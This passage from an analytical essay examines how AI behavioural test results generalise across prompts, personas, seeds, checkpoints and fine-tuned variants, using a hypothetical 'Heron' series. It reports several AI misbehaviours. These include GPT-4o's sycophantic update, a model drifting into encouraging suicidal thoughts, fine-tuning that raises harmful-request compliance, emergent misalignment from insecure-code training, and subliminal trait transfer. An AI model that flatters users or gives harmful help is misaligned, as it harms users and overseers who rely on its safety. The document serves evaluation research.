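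Transparency is also open to doubt because a brain may reorganise after an injury. A patient who has spent years finding ways around a reading problem may rely on strategies that healthy readers never use. Robertson and colleagues (1993) raise the possibility of reorganisation in *Cognitive Neuropsychology Is More Than Single-Case Studies* and argue that group studies are the best way to investigate whether the mind has separable parts. Testing a patient soon after the injury reduces this problem, and so does looking for the same pattern in other patients.

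The patient who can't read "blick" may struggle just because invented words are harder, so that damage to a single all-purpose reading system would affect them first. To test this, researchers look for a patient with the opposite problem, who reads "blick" correctly but stumbles over irregular words such as "yacht". Difficulty alone can't easily explain both patients. Showing this pair of opposite patterns, called a double dissociation, takes two cases because the claim is about a difference.

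Caramazza's objection to averaging has held up better, at least where researchers don't know in advance what is damaged. To average patients safely, a researcher must first show that they have lost the same component, which means analysing each patient separately. By then the average adds precision but little new information about the architecture. Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, reject the idea that only single patients can support conclusions about normal function. They consider the contrast between groups and single cases unprofitable and would rather ask how researchers should form useful abstractions from patients' behaviour. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, treats the field as a problem of inferring hidden structure from the behaviour of healthy and brain-damaged people. On that view, investigators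 can learn different things from a single case or a group depending on the assumptions they are willing to make first.

An engineer who switches off part of Heron 4's network has an advantage over the neuropsychologist, because she knows exactly what she has damaged. If Heron 4 can then no longer add but still translates well, she has learned something about how it works, provided that the rest of the network hasn't compensated in a misleading way. The finding holds for every copy of Heron 4 with the same weights, because they all have the same architecture. Extending it to Heron 7 requires evidence that post-training did not change this part of the network's organisation. To extend it to another company's model, she would need something close to Caramazza's universality to hold for networks that different teams trained separately.

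### Many observations of a few individuals

Caramazza's argument concerns patients, but some researchers also defend small samples of healthy people. After several well-known psychology findings failed to replicate, reformers recommended larger samples. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, reply that more participants won't fix weak measurement, weak theories or poor experimental control. They favour designs that take many measurements of a few people. In their simulations of experiments on the stages of processing behind a response, these designs had more statistical power than designs with many participants, and their results were easier to interpret.

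Such designs treat the individual as the unit of replication. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* explains that each individual is its own experiment, so testing a second individual replicates the first experiment. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus established the forgetting curve mostly by memorising lists of syllables himself. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner likewise preferred studying one rat for a thousand hours to studying a thousand rats for an hour each.

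*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* takes the opposing view, warning that studies with too little power usually miss real effects. When they do find one, it is often because the effect happened to be unusually large in that sample. Both sides can be right, because power depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. The power to detect an effect within one person comes from the number of measurements of that person, but estimating an average over a population also requires enough people.

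Suppose the ten Heron models drop correct answers in about half of conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between models, and a tester can run 1,000 conversations. Running all of them with Heron 4 would give that model's rate with a standard error of about 1.6 points. But the rate could easily be 15 points off as an estimate of the series average, and more conversations with Heron 4 wouldn't help. Running 100 conversations with each model would give the series average to within about 1.6 points and each model's own rate to within about 5.

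Smith and Little think psychology should first look for systematic relationships within individuals and treat estimating such averages as a secondary aim. A researcher trying to understand how memory works may well agree, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the Heron series in schools needs to know about all the models that schools could buy.

A series of single cases can support a wider claim. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* distinguishes direct replication, which repeats a study on other individuals from the same population, from systematic replication, which extends it to other populations or settings. For Heron, a direct replication would repeat the test on Heron 5 and Heron 6, and a systematic one might try assistants from another company or conversations in Turkish. A result that holds in both is harder to attribute to a peculiarity of Heron 4.

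### Counting how many individuals show an effect

A researcher with a series of cases will eventually want to write that "people" or "Heron models" behave in a certain way. Speelman and McGann complain that such sentences rarely specify how many individuals they cover. A reader can't tell whether "people" means everyone, 90% of them or just over half. Speelman and McGann recommend counting the individuals who show an effect, which requires researchers to define what counts as showing it and say in advance what proportion they would call "most". Speelman and McGann suggest 80%.

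Speelman and McGann invented four sets of 50 scores to show what readers can miss in an average. Each score represented one person's change between two tests. In every set, the average improvement was about 57 points and was highly significant on a standard test. Everyone improved in two of the sets, but some people got worse in the other two. Speelman and McGann argue that the first set would justify the statement "people improve under these circumstances" and the last wouldn't. Yet 44 of the 50 people in the last set improved, and that 88% exceeds their own benchmark for "most". The last set therefore refutes "everyone improves" but supports "most people improve". A writer who reports the count has to choose between those two claims.

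They also reanalysed one of Speelman's earlier experiments, in which 40 participants practised telling dangerous skin lesions from harmless ones. The original report concluded that training improved accuracy by 12 to 15%. In the reanalysis, the largest improvement that at least 80% of the trained participants reached was only 2.5 percentage points.

That contrast is less damaging to the original report than it looks. A level that 80% of people reach will nearly always be lower than the average. Chance also affects each person's score. Many of the scores are multiples of 3.33, which suggests tests of about 30 pictures. With so few pictures, chance alone would typically change the difference between a person's two scores by about 11 points, so some participants who seemed to get worse may have learned something. Speelman and McGann acknowledge that a researcher may need many measurements of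 each person to decide whether that person shows an effect, which brings their proposal close to Smith and Little's.

For the Heron series, an average rate of 60% could mean that all ten models drop about 60% of their answers, or that six drop nearly all and four almost none. A count would find ten pliable models in the first case and six in the second, if the tester had run each model often enough to classify it. Generalizing from the count to a larger group also requires enough models. If the ten were a random sample from a much larger group and eight were pliable, the 95% confidence interval for the whole group would run from about 44% to 97%. With 400 pliable models out of 500, it would run from about 76% to 83%. But if the series contains only these ten models and the tester has examined them all, "eight of the ten are pliable" fully describes the series until the company releases Heron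 11.

### Saying which population a finding covers

A count is useful only if readers know which group it describes, and a large sample doesn't guarantee that. *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* observes that studies with many participants often define their population poorly and rely heavily on whichever undergraduates were available. A study like this with 500 participants may not indicate whether its authors expect the result to hold for pensioners.

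In 2017, the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of the constraints on its generality. Researchers would name the population to which they expect their finding to extend, explain why, and say which features of the materials, procedure and setting they believe the result depends on. Others repeating the study could then draw participants from the same population, or deliberately go outside it to find where the effect stops.

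The proposal suits single cases well because it lets authors make a general claim without pretending that their sample proves it. A careful statement for the first Heron test might read: "We tested one checkpoint of Heron 4 under its default system prompt, using factual questions in English. We expect the result to hold for other factual questions in English, because it was similar across the twelve subjects we tried. We have no evidence about other Heron models, whose post-training differed." If a colleague then tries new questions of the same kind and Heron 4 keeps its answers, that counts against the original claim. The same result from Heron 11 would leave the claim intact and add information about a model the statement didn't cover.

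## Personas and settings: one set of weights, several behavioural profiles

The careful statement about Heron 4 applies to one checkpoint "under its default system prompt". A school that buys Heron 4 will probably write its own system prompt, so it needs to know whether the result holds under other prompts. This question concerns premise 2 of the argument from shared causes, that the tendency extends beyond the tested configuration.

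### How settings change the output of fixed weights

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from all the text so far, so the same weights can give different answers when the text changes.

System prompts and assigned characters influence a model's replies through attention. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that for each token the network stores keys, which indicate what kind of information is there, and values, which contain the information. At a later token, the network compares a query with the stored keys and retrieves the values whose keys match best. If the system prompt says "You are a blunt tutor", that information stays available throughout the reply and can make "No" a more likely opening than "Good point".

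A reasoning mode also adds text to the model's input, but the model writes this text itself, as intermediate steps before its answer. Two runs that happen to reason differently can therefore answer the same question differently.

The best-known sampling setting, temperature, controls how strongly the software favours more likely tokens. Suppose Heron 4's reply to an objection depends on a single token, with a 40% probability of giving way and a 60% probability of standing firm. At a temperature of 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged, so Heron 4 gives way in 40% of runs. At 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the chance of giving way falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. At 0, the software always picks the more likely token, so Heron 4 never gives way. Testers using the same weights and prompt could therefore report different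 rates if they used different temperatures.

### Personality scores depend on the prompt

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality questionnaires to 18 language models. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The researchers used two tests of the Big Five traits, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. They placed one of 50 short self-descriptions, which mentioned things like a favourite holiday, before each item. They also used five wordings of the instruction and five of the rating scale, which produced 1,250 versions of every test.

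The team then checked whether the two Big Five tests agreed, for example whether a version of the prompt that produced a high extraversion score on the long test also produced one on the short test. The average correlation was about zero in the base models of Meta's Llama 2 series, about 0.6 to 0.8 in the chat versions, and 0.90 in GPT-4o. All the base models failed these checks, and among the models trained to follow instructions, larger ones generally did better.

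Each of these correlations is calculated across 1,250 prompts given to one checkpoint, much as Ana's is calculated across her own sessions. A high value means that the prompts rank in a similar order on both tests, which is only possible if different prompts produce different scores. The study therefore shows that the questionnaires can consistently measure the character a prompt produces, but not that the checkpoint keeps one character when the prompt changes.

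In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues used 104 adjectives, with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", to request each of five personality traits at nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. For Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, scores differed by an average of 3.67 points between the lowest and highest requested levels, out of a possible 4. Requesting extreme levels of all five traits at once worked less well.

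The requested traits also appeared in social media posts that four models wrote under the same 2,250 prompts. The researchers rated the posts with software that estimates personality from text. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The comparison favours the models because the prompts deliberately covered everything from extremely low to extremely high levels of each trait, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation.

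The larger assistants can take on a requested personality profile, and that capability belongs to the checkpoint. A claim that one of them is itself agreeable needs other evidence. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that recent models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, but also that their scores vary systematically with the assigned persona.

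### Labels, question order and response scales

Prompt changes that don't give a model a new persona can also change its behaviour. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study in which GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives and to put humans before animals. Many of these preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Lin also cites prompt formats that changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". On a questionnaire that reverse-scores the introvert item, those two answers would produce an unremarkable average score for extraversion.

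In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave questionnaires to 29 models, most of them open. They asked the questions in 250 random orders, each time within a single conversation. Answers to the same question varied with the order even at temperature 0, which removes nearly all sampling randomness. Larger models were more consistent, but even for those with over 400 billion parameters, answers had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

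Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, which is a lot to conclude from that figure. A model that answers 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. The figure is also for single questions, whereas a trait score averages about nine of them, which would reduce the spread to roughly 0.1 if their errors were independent. Some other results are harder to dismiss. Turning on reasoning generally made answers more variable, although one might expect the opposite. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made the smaller models less consistent and the largest ones more consistent, so a tester can't assume that it affects models of all sizes in the same way.

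The response format can change whether a model seems more responsive to evidence or to pressure. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) wrote 36 scenarios to which they could add relevant evidence for a conclusion, pressure from someone who wanted that conclusion, or both. They measured how much more often an addition moved the answer towards the conclusion than away from it, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the small open model Qwen3-8B had to choose between opposing, supporting and being uncertain, evidence scored 0.35 and pressure 0.12. When it had to recommend an action on a five-level scale, evidence scored −0.04 and pressure 0.18.

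Guo and Cui also compared Qwen with a Llama model of the same size. Under each model's usual settings, Qwen responded more to evidence in all three formats. Once both models used the same sampling settings with reasoning off, the gap shrank in two formats and reversed in the third. Many of the study's intervals are wide, so it doesn't establish which model responds more to evidence, but it does show how a difference in settings can be mistaken for a difference between checkpoints.

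### How far two runs of one model agree

These examples suggest that answers depend heavily on format. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a result from one format can still predict another when a model judges uncertain facts. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For each case they gave a model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the fact was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

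Their statistical model assumes that one number *z*, between 0 and 1, underlies all 16 answers to a case. They interpret *z* as the language model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision,

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), β is positive, and each kind of decision has its own α and β. A "yes" becomes more likely as *z* rises and reaches 50% when logit(z) = −α/β. If the prompt says to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, and the language model follows that instruction, the 50% point should be at z = 0.2.

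Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the three probability reports to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the reports. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did considerably worse, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of this.

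These results make premise 2 more plausible for strong recent models than the older examples of reversed preferences suggest. But they cover only yes-or-no factual judgments, and a model could make consistent judgments about kidney disease while flattering users under one system prompt and not another.

The same study compared runs of the same checkpoint, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per area, the researchers sampled five pieces of reasoning, then five probability estimates after each piece. About half the variation in the estimates for a case was between the pieces of reasoning. This share would have been near zero if the reasoning had made no difference and one if it had fully determined the estimate.

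Smolin and Wilder then repeated the predictions between reports and decisions with 20 pieces of reasoning per case. In one condition, the reports and decisions followed the same reasoning. In the other, the evidence came from a different run on the same case. Evidence from a different run still predicted the answers better than chance, but evidence from the same run generally improved the predictions, "sometimes substantially". A transcript therefore predicts the rest of its own conversation better than it predicts another user's, even when both users have the same checkpoint and settings.

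### Persona vectors and the default assistant

The studies described so far look only at outputs. Other researchers look for personas in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait or character. Researchers can measure how far the activations lie along this direction, or push them further along it. Tosato and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found such directions for traits including sycophancy, and used them to monitor changes in a model's character and predict unwanted ones.

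Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped where the default assistant lies among other characters. They told three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per role, and the researchers averaged its activations over the answers in which it took on the role. They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

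In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to the consultant end of this direction and somewhere in the middle of the other main directions. A parallel analysis of 240 traits also separated assistant-like traits, such as calm and methodical, from traits such as flippant and bitter.

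The team defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activations and the average across the roles. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer. This shows that the direction causally affects behaviour. Pushing two base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, so at least part of the direction exists before post-training.

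Lu and colleagues also followed conversations of up to 15 turns in which another AI model played the user. The models stayed near the default during coding and writing tasks. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, without anyone asking them to change character. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position along the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous reply.

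A set of isolated coding questions would therefore measure a model near its default and miss what happens in a long conversation with someone in distress. In one case study, Llama drifted away from the assistant role during such a conversation and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Distance along the axis doesn't measure harm, since the models gave harmful answers more often when playing demons than when playing angels, even though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

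### The character, the default persona or the weights

People disagree about what a behavioural profile describes. In the role-play account that Murray Shanahan and colleagues published in 2023, a language model can play many characters, and a profile describes the one it is playing in the conversation. The best argument for this view is how easily one set of weights produces opposite profiles. Flan-PaLM 540B gave nearly the lowest and nearly the highest possible personality scores on request, so a high neuroticism score would not show that the network itself is neurotic.

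But the weights also determine which character appears when a prompt leaves the choice open. An actor who could play anyone but plays a flatterer nine nights out of ten has a tendency of his own. Beckmann and Butlin make the related objection that the role-play picture understates how much models' safety and usefulness depend on one persona, the helpful assistant that developers deliberately train.

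This suggests attributing the profile to the trained default persona. Users mostly interact with this persona, and developers such as Anthropic write documents describing the character they want it to have. Lu and colleagues found it in much the same place in three models from different companies. A profile of the default persona is probably the most useful kind for a customer who wants to know what an assistant will usually do.

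The default persona doesn't hold in every conversation. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to it, and in their therapy-like conversations, models left it under ordinary conditions. A company that builds a product on the checkpoint may also replace the default persona with its own. A result for the default persona is then weak evidence about the product, even though the weights are identical.

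A third possibility is to ascribe the profile to the weights, so that it describes the range of characters they can produce and the conditions that bring each one out. This is attractive because the weights stay fixed when the prompt changes, and because someone worried about misuse needs to know the whole range. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the idea that we talk to the model, partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts to be described coherently. That is a serious objection to treating the weights as a single mind with beliefs and desires, but a behavioural profile can be less coherent than a mind. It can record that Heron 4 gives way in 20% of conversations under one system prompt and 80% under another, much as a chemist records a substance's solubility at different temperatures. Guo and Cui propose profiles of this kind, which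 list every measurement with the conditions that produced it.

A more practical objection is that nobody can test every prompt, and an overall rate depends on which prompts customers use as well as on the checkpoint. With rates of 20% under the first system prompt and 80% under the second, Heron 4's average would be 50% if customers used the two equally and 26% if nine in ten used the first.

For testing, the weights seem the best subject for a claim, as long as the claim names the test conditions. The role-play account is right that a single transcript describes one character, and the default persona is the most important entry in the checkpoint's behavioural profile. This doesn't settle where a mind would be, if there is one. Beckmann and Butlin consider the model within a single conversation a strong candidate, along with two persona-based views, but a tester can report how often a behaviour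 occurs without choosing among them.

### What a tester has to vary

One verified success is enough for a capability claim, but to ascribe a *tendency* to the checkpoint, a tester should vary at least these things:

- the wording of the questions, the labels and order of the options, and the response format;
- the system prompt, including prompts that real customers use and some that assign another character;
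- the reasoning mode and the sampling settings;
- the length and subject of the conversation, including emotional ones if users will have them.

Each configuration also needs repeated runs that start afresh. If half the variation in answers lies between pieces of reasoning, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, 25 answers drawn from five pieces of reasoning estimate the average about as precisely as eight answers drawn from eight separate pieces. Lin adds that a trait label needs evidence from behaviour as well as self-reports. For instance, a model that scores high on conscientiousness should also finish its tasks accurately.

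Suppose the tester of Heron 4 can run 1,000 conversations. Four system prompts, two reasoning modes and five wordings make 40 configurations, with 25 conversations in each. A rate from 25 conversations has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the tester shouldn't conclude much from any single configuration. But each system prompt has 250 conversations, which reduces the standard error to about 3 points. If Heron 4 gives way in 58%, 59%, 61% and 63% of conversations under the four prompts, and the wordings and reasoning modes also make little difference, the tester can reasonably attribute the tendency to the checkpoint across prompts of this kind. If the rates are 75%, 72%, 70% and 15%, the average of 58% would hide the main finding. The tester should report that Heron 4 usually gives way under three of the prompts and rarely does under the fourth, and publish the fourth prompt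 so that others can see how it differs.

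## What passes from a base model to its checkpoints and fine-tuned variants

Suppose the tester finds that Heron 4 gives way at much the same rate under every system prompt, so premise 2 of the argument from shared causes seems to hold. Premises 3 and 4 are about other sets of weights. The tendency must come from something the other Heron models share, and their own training must not have removed or masked it. Outsiders can rarely check this for commercial models, but researchers can check it for open ones by training the same network twice or by comparing a model with further-trained versions of it.

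### The same recipe with a different random seed

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Trott used Pythia networks of four sizes, nine of each. Networks of the same size differ only in their seeds, so they are as alike as separately trained networks can be. A finding that doesn't carry over from one seed to another is unlikely to carry over to a different company's model.

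Trott tried this with a simple mechanism. An attention head is a component that, at each token, divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to one. A "1-back" head gives a large share to the token immediately before. For a sentence of *n* tokens, Trott scored each head by

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i,j) is the share that the head gives to token *j* when it processes token *i*. A head with R = 0.8 gives 80% of its attention, on average, to the previous token. Trott ran ten English stories through all 36 networks, at 16 points during training, and recorded the highest-scoring head in each.

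These heads appeared at about the same time in every seed, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' position varied more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

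The correlations slightly overstate the agreement, because every curve starts low, rises and levels off, and any two curves of that shape correlate highly. The similar starting times are better evidence. Trott also chose a mechanism that should be useful to nearly every network, since the previous word is a strong clue to the next one. The same isn't true of a tendency to flatter. He measured where the heads attend but didn't test what they contribute to predictions. He also cites work in which seeds split into two groups with different mechanisms and behaviours, so testing a single seed would have revealed only one group.

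How well a finding carries over depends partly on how specific it is. Trott lists five ways two networks might share a mechanism: what it does, where it is, when it forms in training, how it connects to other components, and which region of the space of possible weights it occupies. Across his seeds, Pythia models develop a 1-back head early in training, but the layer it appears in varies. An engineer who built a monitor around layer 3 would therefore have to find the head again in each new network.

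### Attention patterns in 67 models

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared 67 open models from 38 families, including several base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Their score measures whether two models attend to the same parts of a text. For each document, they averaged the attention each token received across all positions and heads, weighting each head by the size of the output it produced from that token. Because models split text into tokens differently, they compared the models character by character. They removed the effect of position in the document, ranked the characters by attention received, and correlated the two models' rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

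| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 12 | 0.968 |
| Vision-language model and the text model behind it | 3 | 0.941 |
| Same family, different sizes | 22 | 0.889 |
| Same size of Pythia, different seeds | 225 | 0.821 |
| Same architecture, different laboratories | 28 | 0.788 |
| Different laboratories and data | 85 | 0.755 |

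The figure for seeds isn't directly comparable with the others, because it comes from longer stretches of text and includes some tiny networks that agree poorly. Among seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia alone, agreement was 0.900. That is still below 0.968, so post-training seems to change this pattern less than training from scratch with another seed does.

Most of the agreement comes from the text rather than from shared ancestry. Two models from different laboratories, trained on different data, already reach 0.755, while two models reading different documents score only 0.014. Maiorca and colleagues offer an explanation. They prove, under some smoothness assumptions, that two models with nearly the same next-token predictions must also depend on the input tokens in similar proportions, and they find that attention roughly tracks this dependence. Even Mamba and RWKV-4, which have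 no attention mechanism, depend on the input in a way that matches the other models' attention patterns.

This matters for premise 3 because it shows that models can share a cause without sharing any weights. If learning to predict ordinary text is enough to produce a tendency, the tendency should appear in every competent language model, and a tester needn't worry about lineages. But the score describes only which words influence a model. Two models can attend to the same words and respond quite differently, so how similarly related models behave has to be measured directly. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested the base model of Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version on the same 15 benchmarks. The base model scored 17.5 points lower on resisting harmful requests and 34.5 points lower on resisting requests for help with cyberattacks.

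### Successive versions of GPT-4o

Two checkpoints under one product name can behave differently, as GPT-4o's April 2025 update showed. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The new version's replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

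A tester who examined the earlier version and assumed its successor would behave the same way would have been wrong, because one more round of post-training had made premise 4 false.

The case is more useful as a warning than as a measurement, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and so could not publish a rate before and after the update. The evidence for the change is mostly complaints from users and the judgement of OpenAI's own staff. The company's description of the April version as "noticeably more sycophantic" implies that the earlier one was sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI withdrew the whole checkpoint at once, so the withdrawal doesn't show which of the combined changes was responsible. OpenAI said that memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

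OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. Outside testers can also check for it by keeping their prompts and rerunning them after each update. If Heron 4 gave in during 60% of 250 conversations, and the tester repeats them with the next version, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 percentage points. A change of more than about 9 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

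### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

A company that fine-tunes an open assistant for its own purposes usually wants the assistant to go on refusing dangerous requests. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, tested whether it does. They took five instruction-tuned models and fine-tuned each one for four harmless tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, with 9,000 examples per task. They then sent the models harmful requests from three benchmarks. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that drew a harmful answer, according to an automated judge. On average it rose from 32.2% to 39.9%, but the five models differed a good deal:

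| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% |

A tester using only GLM-4-9B would have concluded that harmless fine-tuning does not affect refusals, while one using only the Qwen models would have concluded that it clearly weakens them. The effect also depended on the training task. Training on news articles raised the rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 60%, while training on yes-or-no questions slightly lowered the rate for Llama-3-8B.

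These rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Wang and colleagues gave a sample of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to a different judge, it counted 56 successful attacks in 2,400 evaluations before fine-tuning (about 2%) and 80 afterwards (about 3%). The main judge had found a rise from 32% to 43%. Both judges found that attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning, but the main judge's rates were more than ten times as high.

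In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets, including multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models learned the answer format so thoroughly that they replied to harmful requests with a single letter. The automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although they gave no harmful help. Wang and colleagues also trained their models on tasks with very short answers, so some of the rise they measured could come from the same judging error. With Vishnubhotla and colleagues' settings, harmfulness generally rose early in training and fell again later. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning, and one of the Qwen models had become safer.

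Even repeating the same fine-tuning can produce a model that scores differently on a safety test. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on two general-purpose datasets, five times each, changing only the random seed between runs. They tested every version with 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests that the model fulfilled. But after four passes through one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. This was the most extreme of many cases, so the typical gap is smaller, but it is still large enough to matter to a company comparing two fine-tuning methods from one run of each.

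Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the content of the training data or the process of training made the models less safe. They had the Llama model answer the questions in each dataset, then trained it on its own answers. These contained nothing new to the model, and training on them reduced its safety far less than training on answers written by people. One of the two self-written datasets made the model slightly safer at first. The new material therefore seems to be the main cause, even when it is harmless. There is some doubt about which versions of the models were used. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to repositories named after the base models, and Han and Takahashi found that a base model can be much less safe.

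The researchers in all these experiments made the variants themselves, but Han and Takahashi examined models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B assistant averaged 4.9 points below it on safety. Excluding the base model, which never had the assistant's safety training, the average gap is 3.1 points, and a single variant accounts for most of that. The other six range from 5.7 points below the assistant to 6.2 points above it. Among variants of Qwen3-1.7B, the average safety score didn't fall, and the main change was that the models refused more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so the averages don't estimate how a typical public variant behaves.

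A safety result for an assistant is a poor guide to any particular variant of it. Fine-tuning weakens refusals more often than it strengthens them, but the effect depends on the model, the data and sometimes the random seed, so the buyer of a variant has to test that variant.

Some of the mechanism behind refusals seems to survive fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues extracted a patch from each of their five models, consisting of weight changes that strengthened the model's refusals. They added each patch to all four fine-tuned versions of its model, adjusting only the patch's strength. The average attack success rate fell to 28.4%, below where it had started, and the models did their new tasks as well as before. The same patch could hardly have worked on all four versions if fine-tuning had thoroughly reorganised the network. A variant may therefore inherit the mechanism for refusing, even though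 its refusal rate is easy to change. Because the researchers made a separate patch for each of the five models, this is evidence about descendants of the same model, not about unrelated models.

### When narrow training has broad effects

The subject of a variant's training data does not always predict how its behaviour will change. One would expect training an assistant on computer code to change its programming but not its opinions about people. Betley and colleagues (2025) found an exception, which they called emergent misalignment. *Misaligned* here means acting against the intentions and values that the developer tried to instil.

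Researchers fine-tuned several assistants on examples in which the assistant supplies code with security vulnerabilities. According to the summary in a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

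Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code written for an educational purpose. Neither produced the broad change. The educational version is more informative because the code has the same flaws and only the reason for writing it differs, so flawed code by itself can't be the cause. A natural explanation is that an assistant who quietly hands over dangerous code is a certain sort of character, and that training strengthened this character along with the coding habit. That would fit the evidence that one set of weights can produce many personas, but the comparison doesn't establish this explanation.

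Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals in Fraser and colleagues' experiments, where training on harmless data was enough to make a model more willing to do harm when a user asked for it. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model gave hostile answers to ordinary questions. A variant could pass a test for one of these problems and fail a test for the other.

For premise 4, this means a tester can't rule out a change in behaviour B just because nobody trained the variant on anything resembling B. The result also complicates premise 3. The effect was strongest in two models from different developers and weaker in others, so susceptibility isn't limited to one lineage, but it also isn't equally strong in every model. A warning based on this result would need to cover more than GPT-4o, but not fine-tuned language models in general.

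### Subliminal learning between models with the same base

Related models can also come to share a trait that readers would not find in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student's preference for owls increased too. They called this subliminal learning, and it occurred mainly when the teacher and the student had the same base model.

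Students with a different base generally didn't pick up the signal in the numbers, so it seems to depend on the particular weights that produced it. If the numbers contained some hidden reference to owls, any sufficiently capable student should have been able to pick it up.

A little calculus shows how this could work. Let θ₀ be the weights that the teacher and student start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On some input, the student's output differs from the teacher's by approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

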